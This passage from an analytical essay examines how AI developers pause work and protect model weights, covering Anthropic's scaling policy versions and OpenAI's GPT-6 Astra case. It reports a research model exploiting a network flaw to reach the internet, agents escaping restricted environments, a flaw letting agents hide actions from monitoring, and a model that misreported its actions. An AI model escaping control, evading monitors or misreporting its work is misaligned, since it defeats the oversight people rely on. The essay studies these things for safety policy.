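Anthropic did not spell out what a lock-down involves. Model M's developer could end every experiment that uses the model, withdraw access from all but a few employees, delete spare copies and keep one or two encrypted copies on machines with no outside connection. This would stop most thieves who had not yet broken in, but it would not recover a copy already stolen or protect one that the developer had forgotten about. The developer also needs to keep testing the model to find out how dangerous it is, so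 some testers have to work inside the locked environment, and any of them could cause a leak.

#### When to delete them

Deletion removes the remaining copies as well. A developer can delete encrypted copies by destroying their keys, but any unencrypted copy survives. The developer also keeps the code, the data and the staff's knowledge, and could use them to train the model again. Deletion also makes it harder to investigate why earlier tests missed the danger, because nobody can retest the model.

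Whether deletion is worthwhile depends on how well the weights are locked down. Suppose a locked-down copy of Model M still has a 0.2% chance of being stolen before the upgrade is finished, and replacing the model would cost $200 million in computing and delay. Deleting it makes sense if a theft would cause more than $100 billion in damage on average ($200 million ÷ 0.002). If the lock-down is poor and the chance is 1%, that threshold falls to $20 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer should lock the weights down first and then consider deletion. Deleting older copies that nobody needs is easier to justify, since it costs almost nothing.

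#### When the model is already on sale

Anthropic had a separate rule for a released model that turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown. The company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. If it found an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. It expected the safety margin to make withdrawing a model rarely necessary.

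This keeps the model away from people who do not have it yet, but someone who is already misusing it may keep access until Anthropic finds them. Relying on the safety margin is also questionable here, because if testers underestimated the model, their error may have used up some or all of the margin. The rule for released models dealt only with customers, but the weights may also have spent months under the lower tier, possibly on more machines than an unreleased model's weights, because cloud companies host them too.

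### Interim measures in version 2.2

By May 2025, Anthropic had promised that if a model needed ASL-3 protections the company could not provide at once, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-3 but were faster or simpler to put in place. They had to share the plan with the board.

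For a released model, Anthropic could block some responses, switch users to a weaker model for dangerous subjects, or make its monitoring more sensitive. It would choose whichever safe enough measures changed its customers' experience least. Its example for protecting the weights was the isolated network described earlier.

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if no interim measure was good enough, it would withdraw a released model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was the security of the weights, it wrote, "we will delete model weights." This was firmer than the 2023 promise, which only required executives to discuss deletion, though they had to do so as soon as they found that a model had passed the threshold. Under version 2.2, deletion came up only after interim measures had failed, and company executives, who had a strong reason not to destroy their best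 model, decided whether those measures were good enough. Anthropic expected to need such restrictions rarely. No developer appears to have announced deleting a frontier model because it could not protect it.

Version 2.2 also made the pause more specific. Anthropic would not train a model that matched or exceeded the capabilities, measured by effective compute, of the model it could not yet protect. It would monitor new models during pretraining and pause training on any that reached that level until ASL-3 security was in place and sufficient for the new model.

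Suppose Model M's developer follows this rule while planning a successor with 20 times the effective compute of Model M's predecessor. Model M has six times its predecessor's effective compute, so the developer can train the successor to 30% of its planned effective compute before it has to pause. Smaller projects can continue throughout. But by the time the developer pauses the successor, it has a second model about as dangerous as Model M behind the same inadequate protections. A developer could avoid this by setting the limit at half of Model M's effective compute.

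Anthropic also promised to rehearse its response, including how it would pause training and handle a security incident involving model weights. Rehearsals require few resources and are a good way to find out whether anyone has a complete list of the model's copies.

### The weaker pause commitment in version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It still promised to delay development, but only if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow.

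Anthropic gave three reasons, which reinforce one another. Its test results were ambiguous, which weakened its case for asking others to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. And one company might not be able to achieve the protections required at higher levels alone, as RAND had concluded about SL5. Anthropic could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

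Anthropic now sets itself goals in a published Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress toward them. It describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments". One is to launch ambitious research projects on information security. The company's Risk Reports are meant to address any gap between its own protections and those it recommends for the whole industry.

In most cases, Anthropic no longer has to stop when a model needs more security than the company can provide, but only has to explain the shortfall. An explanation lets governments and customers respond, but it doesn't protect the weights in the meantime.

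Anthropic says its earlier policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards and that it was able to implement ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. This gives some support to the old approach, since the binding version worked at the one tier where Anthropic had to apply it. Anthropic argues that this success may not carry over to higher tiers, where a single developer would have to keep out states. That is plausible, and it fits GovAI's preference for honesty over commitments that a company would not keep.

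Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since defended slowing down rather than stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

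Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe careful management and moderate caution are enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in a company racing to build superintelligence to spread those standards.

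Anthropic slowed down in November 2026, although no pledge required it to. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. It planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to any particular risk.

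This is a better time to delay than week 32, because the next model has no weights to steal. But six weeks is a short time to build new security, and a delay with a planned end date helps only if the company is willing to extend it when the new systems are not ready. Anthropic had just become a publicly traded company, so its shareholders would also have views on whether to extend the delay.

### What OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra

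OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, so delaying the launch would not have been enough.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

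| Date in 2026 | Finding or event | What OpenAI held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Could not rule out Critical | Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Astra work that did |
| August 18 | Still assessing Astra | Many Astra workloads and the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Some Astra training and tests, and smaller training runs |
| September 1 | Confirmed Critical | Some small experimental runs | The large run, restarted on August 28 |
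| September 3 | Began release | Advanced cybersecurity features, for most users | General release |

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, though not purely in response to Astra's rating. On August 18, OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident. On September 1, it described the two-week pause as following the incident. It did not give the pause's start and end dates, so it is unclear how much of the pause came after the August 7 finding.

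#### How the selective pause worked

OpenAI had already used a similar approach after the Hugging Face attack. It stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way of executing code and examined each workload to decide whether it could resume.

OpenAI required its strictest controls for Astra, including stronger isolation for any code the model wrote. It designed the network so that breaking into one workload would not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks. Workloads that did not meet these requirements had to wait until engineers moved them into suitable environments. Safety and alignment research went first, which was sensible because OpenAI needed that research to decide whether the rest could resume.

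OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. Over a year, that is equivalent to running the same models for about ten extra weeks, so permanent monitoring can use as much computing as a long pause would leave idle.

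It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Version 2 called for halting development until the company had specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, yet some Astra training continued. OpenAI could argue that it specified them on August 7, when it listed its new controls. But the list described the controls in general terms, such as "enhanced model weight protections", and gave no standard for judging whether they were adequate.

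#### How OpenAI settled the rating

OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days after its first warning. It reported that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

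This is much more direct evidence than Anthropic had for Claude Opus 4, because testers could watch Astra break into real software. It also suggests that a developer can reasonably act on a preliminary cybersecurity result, because a clearer one may follow within weeks.

#### What remained unclear about theft

On September 1, OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover both malicious people using Astra and the model taking unauthorised actions. Most of the safeguards in that announcement would not work against someone who stole the model. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, but a thief could remove those refusals.

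Besides the measures OpenAI announced on August 7 to protect the weights, its *Safety overview* of the released model mentions stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Encryption protects a stolen file only if the thief doesn't also obtain the key, and the model has to be decrypted somewhere to run. In its announcements of August and September 1, OpenAI did not name the attackers these protections should stop or give a date by which they covered every copy, so Astra's exposure window is unknown.

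#### What outsiders could check

Outsiders had good information about some parts of the case. Users could see what the released model refused to do, and the maintainers of the affected software could confirm the two new flaws once OpenAI reported them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The institute also evaluated how well monitors could detect bad behaviour by the model.

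Such evaluations cannot show where Astra's weights were in August or whether a particular training run had stopped, since a paused run looks the same from outside as an active one. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the Critical rating and the limits on access, but OpenAI assigned the rating itself. To confirm the pause, someone would have needed records of computing use, a list of every copy of the model, and enough access to check both.

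A later review shows that outsiders with such access can find problems that a company's announcements would not reveal. In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and the research organisation Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

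### Full, selective and deployment-only pauses

According to METR, companies' safety policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before suitable protections are ready. METR also notes that each company's policy takes a distinct approach, and the word "pause" can refer to very different actions.

| Kind of pause | What stops | What stays exposed | What should end it |
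|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Training, testing and internal use of the model | Stored weights | Every copy is behind the higher tier, and outsiders fail to break in |
| Selective | Work in environments without the right protections | Stored weights, and work that staff wrongly cleared | Each environment passes the same test before its work resumes |
| Deployment-only | Access by customers | Stored weights and all internal use | Deployment safeguards withstand expert attack, and the weights already have the higher tier |

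#### Stopping almost everything

OpenAI came closest to a full pause in September 2026. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting on September 20 and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before resuming training on October 1. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the company had kept some network connections for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. The ban on internet access described earlier is to last until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate.

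A test attack on the new defences is much better evidence for ending a pause than a statement from engineers that they have finished their work. But finding and fixing many flaws suggests that others remain. Suppose there are 20 flaws and each round of testing finds 80% of those left. Four would remain after the first round and about one after the second. A developer should therefore keep testing until a round finds nothing serious, ideally with new testers for that round. Some testers should also play the part of human thieves and dishonest employees, because testing whether a model can escape doesn't show how well the defences stop people.

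#### Stopping only the riskiest work

A selective pause like Astra's disrupts less work than a full pause and lets safety research continue, but it requires an accurate list of who is using the model and where. Staff also have an incentive to describe their own work as compliant.

A selective pause can also leave the weights exposed for longer. Suppose that stopping all work on Model M leaves $10 million of chip time unused each week. If a full pause frees engineers to finish the twelve-week upgrade in nine weeks, it costs $90 million. With a selective pause, half of the work might resume after three weeks, but the upgrade would take the full twelve. That would cost $75 million ($30 million for the first three weeks and $45 million for the next nine). The developer would save $15 million but keep the weights under the lower tier for three more weeks. It can avoid much of this trade-off by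 locking down all copies immediately and releasing them to one approved environment at a time.

Better controls can make any pause quicker to start. IT Home reports that OpenAI built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. This is useful against a misbehaving model, but it would not stop a thief copying the weights from storage.

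#### Stopping only the release

OpenAI used a deployment-only pause for GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the model had not been good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Holding back a release is a reasonable response to a model that behaves badly with customers. To justify ending the pause, the developer only needs to show that the new version behaves better in the same tests and in harder ones.

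Withholding a model from release is a poor response to finding that it needs a higher security tier. In November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, described a debate among employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about their unreleased models. One option was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories, and another was to stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk. If developers keep building their best models without releasing them, their laboratories will hold a growing number of valuable weights.

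Anthropic may be moving towards rules that cover development as well as releases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that, according to the company's October roadmap, policies against dangerous releases may need to be paired with measures on the speed of research.

#### Who decides that the evidence is good enough

OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to move a model to internal use or release, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Reviewers like these could also decide when to end a pause, but only if they can refuse to end it and the company has written down in advance what evidence they need.

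Before resuming work on Model M, the developer could require a complete list of copies, proof that each one is protected at the higher tier, and a failed attempt by outside experts to steal a harmless file as large as the weights. Neither a competitor's new release nor the company's planned restart date should count as evidence. If the developer claims that the original test gave a false alarm, it should first have to produce a new test and run it on Model M while the weights are still locked down.
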